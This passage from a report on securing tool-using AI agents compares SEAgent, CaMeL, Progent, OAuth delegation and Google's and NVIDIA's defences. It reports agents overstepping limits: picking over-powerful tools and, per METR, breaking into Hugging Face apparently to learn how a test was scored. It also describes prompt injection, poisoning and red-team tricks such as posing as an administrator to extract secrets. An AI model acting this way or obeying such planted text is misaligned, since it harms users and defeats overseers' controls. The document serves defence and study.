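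That depends on how SEAgent interprets the wildcard that Ji and colleagues put in the middle of the path. They explain that wildcards cover indirect routes, but their published algorithm compares a rule only with paths of the same length. As written, it would match one wildcard to exactly one agent, and the rule would miss the ServiceNow attack, in which the text passed through two. One of their own examples, in which a text message travels through two agents before the second tries to uninstall Slack, seems to require a wildcard that can match more than one agent. The program may therefore match longer paths than the published algorithm can, but a company should test this before relying on it.

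The same rule can block legitimate work. Suppose a manager who is entitled to request the change submits the ticket, and the administrator asks the agent to carry it out. The agent uses the same two tools, so SEAgent denies the call again. The label applies to the ticket tool rather than to each ticket, so SEAgent can't distinguish the manager's text from the outsider's.

SEAgent also does not determine whether the text influenced the action. If the administrator asks in one request for a ticket summary and an unrelated correction to a record, the rule blocks the correction once the agent has read the ticket. Ji and colleagues define escalation in terms of a minimal set of actions, T_q. The rules don't calculate this set and use the origin of information as a substitute.

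This substitute would work poorly for the homeowner who wanted to admit his daughter. If the message tool were labeled EXTERNAL, the rule would stop the agent from admitting the attacker, but it would also keep out the daughter, because her ID came from the same message. Ji and colleagues do not report running SEAgent on that request.

A company can also write finer rules that check a call's arguments, such as whether an email address belongs to a trusted domain. Ji and colleagues mostly avoided such rules because an attacker may be able to manipulate the arguments.

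### Memory across requests and agents

SEAgent clears both the graph and the agents' context after each round, meaning the work on one user request. If it kept the graph, an old web search would count against every later action. Clearing only the graph would leave any planted instruction in an agent's context, where it could take effect during the next request with no path recorded in the graph.

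A separate memory stores users' requests and the results from tools and databases, along with their sources. When a new request arrives, a language model selects the relevant entries and returns only their index numbers. SEAgent then restores the original text of those entries to the agent's context and redraws the arrows from their sources. If the administrator says "now do what that ticket asked", the ticket returns with the label of the tool it came from, and the rule applies again. The model can choose the wrong entries, but it can't change their text or recorded sources.

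Each agent has its own memory, and SEAgent keeps each user's history and graph separate. Text from one user's conversation therefore can't remain in an agent's context and influence another user's conversation.

But text can also persist outside this memory. An agent might copy an outsider's words into a note with a low-sensitivity tool and later read the note with a tool labelled TRUSTED. Because SEAgent's labels are static, the copied words would count as trusted. He et al. found a similar problem in coding agents, where outsiders' text gained authority when a harness passed it on. Ji et al. suggest labels that change at runtime as future work, but note that static labels make decisions predictable and easier to audit.

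### Five attack routes and four earlier defences

Ji and colleagues derive their attack routes from a formal model that lists everything an agent can receive and every action it can take. The five routes are:

- a malicious user's own request (direct prompt injection);
- hostile text in a tool's result (indirect prompt injection);
- hostile text in a database that an agent searches, known as RAG poisoning after retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of giving a model retrieved text;
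- a message from one agent that induces another to misuse its tools, which they call a confused deputy attack;
- an unauthorised tool call by an unverified agent from an outside supplier.

The researchers used the simulated smart home to attack three defences for single agents. One of these, SecAlign, trains a model to resist injected instructions. They joined a guest's instruction to the owner's request and found that the attack remained highly feasible, but gave no success rate. This was a hard test for SecAlign because the two people's words arrived as one request, with nothing reliable to separate them.

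IsolateGPT uses a central planner, the Hub, to assign each step to an isolated component called a Spoke. Poisoned database text that reached the Hub corrupted the plan. Poisoned text that reached a Spoke could also enable an attack, because the Hub created anonymous Spokes for some intermediate steps and did not check their permissions properly.

The third defence was CaMeL, whose fixed plan did not stop the attacker from replacing the daughter's ID. CaMeL also supports policies about who may supply an ID, but Ji and colleagues mention no such policy. The test therefore shows that a fixed plan alone is insufficient, but CaMeL with such a policy might have stopped the attack.

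The fourth target, AIOS-AutoGen, runs several agents that broadcast messages to one another, which is how the search agent in the confused-deputy example reached the smart-lock agent. A harmless search agent could pass on the same request after reading planted text. Similar attacks worked on the standard version of AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, whose agents send messages directly to each other. The SEAgent paper demonstrates these attacks but gives no success rates for the multi-agent systems.

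### No successful attacks on two benchmarks

For larger tests, Ji and colleagues used InjecAgent, with 80 tools, and AgentDojo, with 74 tools for banking, Slack, travel and office work. They compared SEAgent with IsolateGPT and with an undefended agent that kept its full history. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, and the ranges for InjecAgent cover three types of harm or data.

| Test | Undefended agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
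|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, harmful actions | 7.2–21.8% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43.3–46.1% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, extended with poisoned databases | 49.7–80.0% | 43.0–54.5% at the Hub; 3.3–5.9% at a Spoke | 0% |
| AgentDojo, overall | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

The InjecAgent results are good evidence that the model still attempted harmful calls and SEAgent's rules stopped them. The rules took effect about as often as attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. In the tests on financial data theft, for example, they took effect 50% of the time, while 46% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent.

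For AgentDojo, Ji and colleagues report neither how often the rules intervened nor how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete. *Conflux* (2026) points out that an AgentDojo run can end without a violation because the agent attempted nothing that had an effect. This is a concern for SEAgent because of how it labels tools. Searching a user's contacts is labeled EXTERNAL, UNFILTERED and READ, and sending email is labeled EXECUTE with MODERATE sensitivity, so the main rule stops an agent that has looked up a colleague's address from emailing her. Another rule denies any email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data, and the contact search is also labeled as reading such data.

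If an agent can't answer email, instructions to email strangers are unlikely to work. The 0% score may therefore come with a large loss of usefulness in ordinary office work, which this part of the evaluation did not measure.

*Conflux* also cautions that InjecAgent measures whether attacks succeed, not whether a defence has recorded every source or has the right policy. The email rule fits InjecAgent's data-theft tests closely because those attacks all send the stolen data by email. The score shows that Ji and colleagues' rules work on that benchmark, but another company would have to write and label its own rules.

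There is less evidence for the other routes. Ji and colleagues tested the rule for messages between agents and unverified agents only on a case study, the search agent and the smart lock, where SEAgent blocked the call to open the door. They ran no experiments on malicious users because they rely on keeping users' histories separate.

The benchmarks also use prepared attacks, although the threat model assumes an attacker who knows the system's architecture and tools. Such an attacker would look for a source labeled TRUSTED or a harmful tool labeled LOW, since the rules do not depend on wording and rewording an attack would not help. Nobody seems to have published an attack of this kind on SEAgent.

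### Ordinary tasks, tokens and delay

Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, which has 52 tools and 214 tasks, to measure SEAgent's effect on legitimate work. In one version, they merged each conversation into a single request and turned SEAgent's memory off, and in another, they kept the original conversations and turned the memory on. The table gives the share of tool calls and arguments that matched the correct answer.

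| Tools per task | Undefended, one request | IsolateGPT, one request | SEAgent, one request | Undefended, conversation | SEAgent with memory, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| 3 or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

With single requests, SEAgent took 9 to 13 seconds on average, about the same as the undefended agent, while IsolateGPT took 22 to 64 seconds. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks with one or two tools and 5.1% of the longer tasks. IsolateGPT's false positive rate was 18.3% for tasks with two tools and 5% to 6% for the others.

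SEAgent's 5.1% false positive rate comes from two tasks. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as TRUSTED in real use. That would remove the false positives, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, and text from public channels is UNFILTERED under their own labelling instructions.

The low rate also depends on the benchmark. Many of API-Bank's tools are labeled LOCAL, including those that read reminders and health data, and the main rule does not apply to text from LOCAL tools. An assistant that works mostly with email and cloud documents would probably trigger the rule much more often.

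With memory switched on, overall correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, which Ji and colleagues call modest. Correctness on two-tool tasks fell further, from 74.4% to 50.0%, and they do not explain why. The memory model may have failed to restore information that the second tool needed. SEAgent also used about a third more tokens, and one-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. Ji and colleagues attribute most of this increase to the fixed overhead of running the memory on short conversations.

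On the AWS benchmark, which has longer tasks, Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with P2PEnv, an undefended system in which agents message each other directly and keep their full history. They used 30 travel tasks with nine agents and 30 mortgage tasks with five. With SEAgent, overall success rose from 72.0% to 74.2% on travel tasks and from 52.5% to 63.1% on mortgage tasks, while token use fell by 32% and 39%, respectively. Travel tasks took about as long with either system, but mortgage tasks took 34.0 seconds with SEAgent instead of 29.7, and users had to send slightly more messages in both.

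These gains show that selective memory can save tokens in long jobs, but they are not evidence about access control, because a language model simulated the tools, and Ji and colleagues did not label the tools or enforce any rules. SEAgent's decision program still ran and added less than six milliseconds on average, but the test did not measure its speed with a company's full set of labels and rules.

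*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that researchers have no agreed criteria for comparing agent authorization systems, and recommends measuring wrongful denials, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Ji and colleagues measured wrongful denials and delay on API-Bank, but did not test how much of a burden it is for users to answer SEAgent's questions.

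*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested the security tool OpenShell on two attacks and two legitimate uploads. Under a permissive policy, the agent disclosed data through a permitted channel in both attacks. A strict policy that cut off the network prevented the disclosures but also broke both uploads. Two trials of each kind are too few to establish a rate, and the test did not include SEAgent, but SEAgent's main rule forces a similar choice.

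### How CaMeL, Progent and MiniScope differ

SEAgent tracks information as it moves from tool to tool, while CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, tracks individual values. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's quarantined model turns untrusted text into a constrained form, such as a list of client names. A policy then checks each tool call using its arguments and their recorded origins. In principle, such a policy could distinguish between an ID taken from the owner's address book and one taken from a guest's message, even if the agent had read both.

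The trade-off between safety and usefulness remains despite this precision. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns using the model MiMo-v2.5 in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL with policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Randori, another system in the comparison, was nearly as secure without that loss.

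According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation was outside what CaMeL is meant to cover. A user told the agent to make a payment according to a document that an attacker controlled. The same problem arises when an administrator asks an agent to do whatever a ticket requests, because knowing that an instruction came from the ticket isn't enough to decide whether the agent should follow it.

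CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, cites a finding by Garby and colleagues that a value can keep its trusted label even when untrusted data determined which part of the program set it. Repeated attempts after a policy refusal can also leak information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL assumes a trusted request and correct policies, and that flows that are each permitted may combine into a harmful one.

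*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does not track origins. A language model reads the user's task and writes rules for the tools and arguments the task needs. A separate program checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows, the opposite of SEAgent's default. If the administrator asks only for a ticket summary, the agent should have no permission to change records, whatever the ticket contains.

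The task may turn out to need more access, so Progent can revise its rules as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, a revision P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules allow anything the old ones forbade. If they do, a person or a preset rule must approve the change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that hostile tool results could cause Progent to loosen its rules, and this safeguard appears to address that weakness.

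A narrower rule can still be unsafe. If the original rules let the smart-home agent admit any ID because the owner had not supplied his daughter's, a revision that allowed only the attacker's ID would count as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without approval. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs.

With OpenAI's gpt-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and on ASB, another benchmark, from 70.3% to 3.9%, while the agents remained as useful as before. But these tests assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, so the solver's comparison prevented no attacks and the improvement came from the rules the model wrote. The initial rules alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of revisions on AgentDojo needed approval, which is encouraging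 for a company that wants a person to check them.

MiniScope limits the agent's rights rather than tracking the information it handles. It works with OAuth scopes, the named sets of permissions attached to many access tokens. Some scopes include others. For example, permission to manage a mailbox may include permission to read it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses this ordering and a cost model to calculate the best set of scopes for a task, but its developers don't discuss whether there may be more than one best set. At the help desk, it could withhold the right to change records from an agent that only summarises tickets. If the task requires that right, the scopes alone don't show whether an administrator or a planted instruction prompted a particular change.

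### Trusted tools and correct labels

Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted supplier. SEAgent labels tools by what they are supposed to do and doesn't inspect what they do once started. In Google's repository, the permitted program Git could start other programs. SEAgent's graph would show one call to a familiar tool, but not the programs that tool then ran.

A tool that runs arbitrary commands is hard to label even if its supplier is honest. In InjecAgent, such a tool has the labels LOCAL, UNFILTERED and EXECUTE, with HIGH sensitivity. A coding agent could use it to fetch an outsider's GitHub issue, and the main rule would not cover the text because it came from a LOCAL tool. If a company extended the rule to LOCAL tools, SEAgent would deny the agent's second command because the output of the first had reached the agent.

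Labelling errors can also create gaps. Ji and colleagues had people and OpenAI's o1 model label InjecAgent's tools independently. Overall agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on sensitivity, which helps determine whether a rule applies, was only 0.77.

The o1 model and the human reviewers disagreed about one tool that opens web pages. o1 labelled it READ with LOW sensitivity, while the reviewers chose EXECUTE with MODERATE sensitivity because the tool could lead users to a phishing site. Under o1's labels, an agent could read planted text and open the attacker's page without triggering the main rule. Ji and colleagues used the human labels where the two disagreed, so the 0% results do not measure how SEAgent performs with automatic labelling alone.

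Even with correct labels, a system would still need to check the user's own rights. If a trainee asks for everyone's salaries, the request creates a path from the trainee through the agent to the tool that reads the HR database. None of SEAgent's four rules matches that path, and without labels for users, they can't distinguish the trainee from an HR officer.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

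Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate their privileges only when hostile input prompts them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. Choosing an unnecessarily powerful tool is often harmless, but it counts as escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition. According to the research organisation METR, agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how their test was scored.

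SEAgent might stop some such actions by accident. An agent that had read an unfiltered web page couldn't use sensitive writing tools for the rest of the round, whatever its reason. But the four rules only match paths that begin with a suspect tool, database or agent, or that carry personal data into an email. SEAgent allows anything its rules don't match, so a trusted agent could still exceed its task without involving any of these. A company could add a rule that asks the user before every highly sensitive action, but users would then have to notice which requests went beyond the task.

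## Delegated identity, narrow tokens and checks outside the model

SEAgent applies the same rules to the trainee and the HR officer because it has no labels for users. Delegated access can fill this gap. The agent presents a token that identifies the person it is working for, and the HR database applies that person's permissions. Companies usually build this with OAuth, a set of standards that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords.

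### A token that identifies two parties

The crudest method is to give the agent the token that the employee received when she logged in. The HR database could not then distinguish her requests from the agent's, and the token might also open the ticket system and everything else she uses. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues specify a way to trade such a token for a more suitable one. At the help desk, the exchange could work like this:

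1. The agent's tool sends the employee's token to the authorisation server, the part of the company's login service that issues tokens. It adds a second token that identifies the agent, names the HR database as the target and asks for permission to read.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this employee. Her own token can specify who has that right.
3. The server issues a new token with the employee as its subject and the agent as its actor. The token also contains the target, an expiry time and the permitted scopes.
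4. The tool sends the new token to the HR database with its request.

The HR database should then check that a server it trusts issued the token, that nobody has altered it, that it is for the HR database and still valid, and that its scopes cover the request. It must also check whether the employee may read that particular record, because a scope such as "read" doesn't specify whose salary the employee may see.

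Jones and colleagues leave the format and security of the tokens to whoever deploys the system. Anthropic describes one deployed version in its instructions for connecting Claude to a supplier's software. The supplier's authorisation server receives a signed statement of who the user is. It verifies the signature and confirms that the statement comes from the issuer registered for that customer. It also checks the statement's type, intended recipient, expiry time and unique number, and which program it was issued to. The server gives Claude an access token only if all these checks pass.

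The agent's own token is optional in the first step. If the tool leaves it out, the database cannot distinguish the agent from the employee, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. If the new token identifies both, the database can log that the employee read a record through the help-desk agent, which a shared account's log can't show.

But the token does not record who wrote a ticket, so it does not help when planted text misdirects an agent working for an administrator.

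Tokens can also record a chain of agents, each acting for the one before, but Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to base its decision only on the user and the current agent. Earlier agents are listed only for information. Under this rule, the smart lock in Ji and colleagues' example could record that the search agent was involved but could not refuse the request for that reason.

Engineers have proposed ways to improve these records. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and validate a chain of actors, for which token exchange has no shared rules. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that different types of token have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user. Both are drafts by individuals and not yet standards.

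### 1,000 records, 40 records and one

Suppose the HR database holds 1,000 records and the help-desk agent's service account can read all of them. An employee who manages a small department can read 40. She asks the agent for one colleague's leave balance, which requires one record. An attacker has planted an instruction in a ticket for the agent to collect every record it can.

If A is the set of records that the agent's own account may read, U the set that the user may read and T the set that the task needs, a system that enforces all three limits lets the agent reach only

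A ∩ U ∩ T,

the records that belong to all three sets. The table shows how many records the manipulated agent can reach if the company enforces only some of them. The third row assumes that the company has given the agent an identity of its own that covers 200 records, including the employee's 40.

| Limits in force | Employee who may read 40 | Administrator who may read 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 1,000 | 1,000 |
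| Delegated access | 40 | 1,000 |
| Delegated access and an agent identity covering 200 records | 40 | 200 |
| Delegated access and a token for one record | 1 | 1 |

Delegated access reduces the employee's exposure by 96%. If the employee herself is the attacker, she could gain 960 records that she has no right to see through the shared account, but none through delegated access.

Delegated access alone changes nothing for the administrator. This matters because an attacker can plant text and wait for a powerful user to read it, as Costello's attacker did at ServiceNow. Limiting the agent's identity helps, but limiting the task helps far more and works equally well for both users.

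A token limited to one record is close to the capabilities Hardy preferred, but the agent can still misuse that record. If the token allows writing as well as reading, planted text could make the agent change the colleague's bank details, so the token must also limit which actions the agent can take.

### Who chooses the record

These figures assume that the manipulated agent can't choose which record the token covers. If the agent's tool requests a token for whatever record the model names, the model can name one record after another. The authorisation server would approve each request, because the administrator may read every record. At one token a second, the agent would have tokens for all 1,000 records in less than 17 minutes.

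The choice therefore has to come from somewhere the model can't influence. For example, the employee could select her colleague's name in a form, and the server could issue one token for that record and no others until she selects again. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate also depends on the model being unable to influence its lists of approved accounts.

This works poorly for open-ended tasks. If the administrator asks which contracts end this month, nobody knows which records the task needs until something has searched them all. An ordinary program could run that search and give the agent only the matching names and dates. But someone would have to write one for each kind of question, and companies use agents partly to avoid that work.

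A token's scopes can also grant more access than a task requires. According to Jones and colleagues, a token requested with several scopes for several services carries every scope at every service. Suppose an agent needs to read from the HR database and write to the ticket system. A single token for both jobs would also let it write to the HR database and read from the ticket system. Two separate tokens would grant only the two permissions it needs.

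A short token lifetime limits how long a thief can use a copied token. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, the new token expires after a minute. This gives less protection against a manipulated agent, which already holds the token and can act at once. If the HR database answers 20 requests a second, the agent can read all 1,000 records within that minute. A short lifetime still helps when a company needs to cut off access, because cancelling the employee's original token does not necessarily cancel the tokens that the server issued in exchange for it.

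### Separate agents and a second approver

Giving each agent its own identity lets a company limit that agent's access more tightly. Google's *Build a Secure Agent with Model Armor and Identity*, an exercise for developers, restricts an agent to a customer-service dataset. Google says the agent can't open administrators' audit logs "even if asked", which is credible because the restriction applies whatever the model does. In the same list, Google says that prompt injection can't manipulate the agent, but this depends on filters and is much harder to guarantee. If an injected prompt got past the filters, the agent could still read about every customer in its dataset.

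Google also describes a warranty claims system that divides the work among three agents. The second agent receives a product's serial number, looks up the warranty terms and returns only a short status, such as "Covered", to the first agent. It also finds the name and address that the third agent needs to arrange a delivery. A serial number leaves little room for planted instructions, unlike the free text that ServiceNow's agents could pass to one another.

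Even a narrow token can allow a dangerous action, because adding someone to the administrators' group takes only one change to one record. A company can require a second administrator, who signs in separately, to approve such changes. Unlike ServiceNow's supervised mode, this would prevent an impostor from approving his own request. The second administrator could also refuse an improper request from a genuine colleague.

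The approver needs to see the exact change and who first asked for it. The software must then permit only that change, or a manipulated agent could get approval for one account and promote another. People also pay less attention the more they have to approve, as Claude Code's users did, so a second approver is more useful for a few group changes each day than for every ticket.

### Google's refund agent

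In August 2026, Google published *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), which gives an example of a customer-service agent surrounded by fixed checks. To handle a shop's returns, the agent reads a customer's request, writes a short Python program to calculate any deduction, records the refund in a database and sends a receipt.

In Saboo and Dong's example attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000 and print the host machine's settings, which may include access keys. An instruction never to refund more than the order total would not reliably stop this, because the model might not follow it. Saboo and Dong assume an attacker can trick the model, so they put three layers of protection around it.

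The first layer is a signature on every change to the database. Each agent has its own service account and signing key, and the key never leaves a dedicated hardware device. The database verifies the signature before it accepts a refund, so an intruder who reaches the database can't add a refund without using the key. Changing an existing refund from $149 to $10,000 would make its signature invalid, and a separate audit program would raise an alert.

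But if the model decides to refund $10,000, the agent's software will sign that refund too. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* explains that the signature links the change to the agent's identity. The signature doesn't prove that the customer was entitled to the money. The audit program in the sample code checks only the refunds it finds, so it would not detect a deleted one.

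The second layer isolates the Python programs that the agent writes. Each runs in gVisor, a sandbox that separates it from the host's operating system, limits its memory and stops it after five seconds. The sandbox has no network connection, so a malicious program can't send the shop's keys to an outside server.

If a customer persuades the model to leave out a deduction, the sandbox will still run the program as written and return the wrong number. The sandbox also restricts only the generated code. The agent's own software, which can sign refunds, runs outside it.

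The third layer, the gateway, checks text before it reaches the model and database queries before they take effect. Its fixed rules block card numbers, certain secrets, phrases typical of prompt injection and refunds above the transaction limit. The gateway is the only layer intended to stop a manipulated agent from signing an excessive refund.

The sample code enforces the limit by blocking any order update that does not contain the text "149.00". That would probably stop the $10,000 refund in the example. But it would also block a $120 refund after a deduction, even though the agent is supposed to calculate deductions. And it would accept an update that contained "149.00" in one place and a different refund amount in another.

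A real shop would have to look up the order, confirm that it belongs to the signed-in customer, and find the price paid, p, and any earlier refunds, e. The gateway could then allow a refund r only if

r ≤ p − e.

Without e, a customer could claim $149 repeatedly. With the full rule, a dishonest customer could gain at most the price of each order. No calculation can establish whether the goods arrived damaged, so a shop that wants to prevent false claims still needs other evidence.

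The list of suspicious phrases is weaker. As published, it would miss Saboo and Dong's own example attack, because the customer's wording differs slightly from every phrase on the list. Their automated test passes because it uses a phrase from the list. Such tests can detect when a later change breaks a rule, but they are poor evidence that the rule will catch attackers who choose their own words.

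Google's example is a demonstration, and Saboo and Dong report no attack rates or results from a shop that uses it. Still, the design correctly keeps the decision about money outside the model.

### What NVIDIA's testers found

The AI Red Team at the chip maker NVIDIA attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published on 30 July 2026, summarises six months of the team's tests on agents, from coding tools to always-on assistants. When the team exploited an agent, it usually found some of the same four failures.

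The most common problem was a lack of access control on the agent itself. Several agents held the credentials of individual employees but answered anyone on the internal network, much like a Copilot Studio agent that runs on its maker's login. The team could misuse those credentials through the agent and often extract them for use elsewhere.

A second failure was giving agents tools that could run any command. Lists of permitted commands offered limited protection, because installing a software package can run code that an attacker has put in it. Even an agent with no command tool could sometimes cause code to run by writing to a file that another program would later execute. Google's code-fixing agent had the same weakness.

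The other two failures were unrestricted internet connections and secrets stored as plain text where the agent could read them. The team found secrets in code repositories, command histories and environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Programmers often put secrets in environment variables to keep them out of files. That is reasonable if only their own code runs in that environment, but an agent that can run commands can print the variables.

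The usual defence was to instruct the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging its requests. The testers regularly got past both. Some agents complied when the testers claimed to be administrators or to be fixing a bug. Others complied after a series of small requests that each seemed harmless.

Controls outside the model worked better. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were "significantly harder to test". Strict limits on outgoing connections forced the testers to do everything through the agent. This made their attacks slower and less reliable, because they had to get around output filters and restart sessions after refusals.

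But those limits did not protect the secrets, because the testers persuaded agents to print them in the chat, a permitted channel. This qualifies NVIDIA's conclusion that properly configured controls are highly effective. Each control closed one route, but a secret that the agent could read remained exposed as long as the agent could send messages to the attacker.

NVIDIA advises companies to keep secrets in a separate program that issues short-lived, narrow tokens when a task needs them, and to revoke each token when the task is complete. It also recommends matching the agent's rights to the user's. Its list of controls, ordered roughly by importance, puts access to the agent first and the use of newer models last. NVIDIA's team found newer models harder to manipulate, but could still subvert nearly all of them with enough time and skill.

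NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how often each control worked, so its ranking is the judgement of experienced testers rather than a measurement. It also recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, among other products.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current rules date from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so software can follow the protocol without checking tokens.

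If an MCP server supports authorisation, the program that connects to it must name the server when requesting a token, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. The server must not pass the token on to another service. For example, the ticket system's server must refuse a token issued for the HR database, even if the token is genuine and the user has access to both systems.

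This prevents one kind of confused deputy problem, in which a server acts on tokens meant for other servers. It doesn't stop a manipulated agent from sending a harmful request to the right server with the right token.

The protocol's advice on scopes is less strict. Programs should request only the scopes they need. If a server doesn't specify which those are, a program should request every scope the server advertises, which is narrow only if the server's developer kept the list short. When an agent needs more access during its work, its program combines the old scopes with the new ones:

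S′ = S ∪ C,

where S is the set it requested before and C the set the server now requires. This saves the user from losing permissions and having to grant them again, but it also means that an agent's access tends to grow over a long session. A task limit would do the opposite and drop the old scopes once the agent no longer needed them.

The token rules apply to servers that agents reach over the web. Servers that run on the user's own machine should take their credentials from the environment instead. NVIDIA's testers found secrets there, so an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to read the credentials.

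In its August roadmap, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team acknowledges that authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", whereas many agents now work for absent users or start other agents that should have less authority. Existing servers often rely on pasted-in access keys or long-lived tokens. The team plans to define how an agent can use its own identity or one that a user has delegated, and this work includes token exchange.

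It also plans to finish the rules for DPoP, a method that requires a program to prove it holds a particular secret key before a server accepts its token. A copied token is therefore useless without the key. DPoP would have made it harder for NVIDIA's testers to use stolen tokens elsewhere, but it would not restrain a manipulated agent whose own software holds the key. The roadmap covers the next six to twelve months and contains no firm commitments.

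### Requirements, drafts and advice

None of these documents is a law, so the mandatory parts of MCP and token exchange are only conditions for conforming to those standards. A customer can require conformity in a contract, but would also have to require authorisation explicitly, because MCP leaves it optional.

Work at NIST, the US standards institute, is at an earlier stage. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues is a draft made up largely of questions. One is whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Others are how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and whether they should tie its identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. A fixed identity makes it easier to trace an agent's actions through logs over months, while a temporary one limits damage by leaving an intruder less to steal.

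NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's description of the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a demonstration project, which could show companies how to combine existing standards but would not require them to do so.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes identity and privilege abuse in its top ten risks for agents. That list, NVIDIA's recommendations and the NCSC's guidance on prompt injection are all advice. A company can use them to decide what to check, but they do not show that any particular product has passed those checks.

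### Prompts, upkeep and broken automation

The most visible drawback of delegated access is having to ask users for consent. Under MCP's standard arrangement, each user approves access to each server. If 500 employees use eight servers each, they must give 4,000 approvals before anyone needs extra scopes. InfoQ (2026) reports that companies consider the repeated prompts a major problem, and according to the protocol's rules, badly chosen scopes can cause more of them.

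An extension that became stable in June 2026 removes most of these prompts. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) describes how a company can grant access centrally through its login service. Employees sign in once and find the approved servers already connected. InfoQ names Anthropic, Microsoft and the login provider Okta among the adopters.

Central approval probably leads to better decisions than a prompt that employees click through without reading. But an employee who needs only the ticket system may have an agent that is also connected to the HR database, because an administrator approved both for her whole department. The extension controls only which servers she can reach, so the company still needs narrow scopes and task limits to restrict what the agent does there.

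Narrow limits need constant maintenance. Each service defines its own scopes, and a service that offers only "read" and "write" can't enforce a one-record limit until its developers add a narrower scope. Someone also has to update the rules when the shop changes its refund policy or the help desk takes on a new kind of request. Automated tests like those in Google's example can catch accidental rule changes, but a person has to decide what the rules should be.

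Rules that aren't kept up to date block legitimate work. Google's sample limit would reject partial refunds, and denying outgoing connections by default, as NVIDIA advises, will stop a coding agent from installing a package until someone allows the package's source. A short-lived token can also expire during a long job. The program can use a refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user again, but anyone who steals the refresh token may be able to do the same.

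Agents that run overnight are the hardest to fit into delegated access, because no user is present to sign in. A company could give such an agent its own identity, with access to only the records its fixed job requires. This takes more work than pasting in a powerful key that never expires, and the company will see no difference in how well the agent runs until somebody misuses the key.
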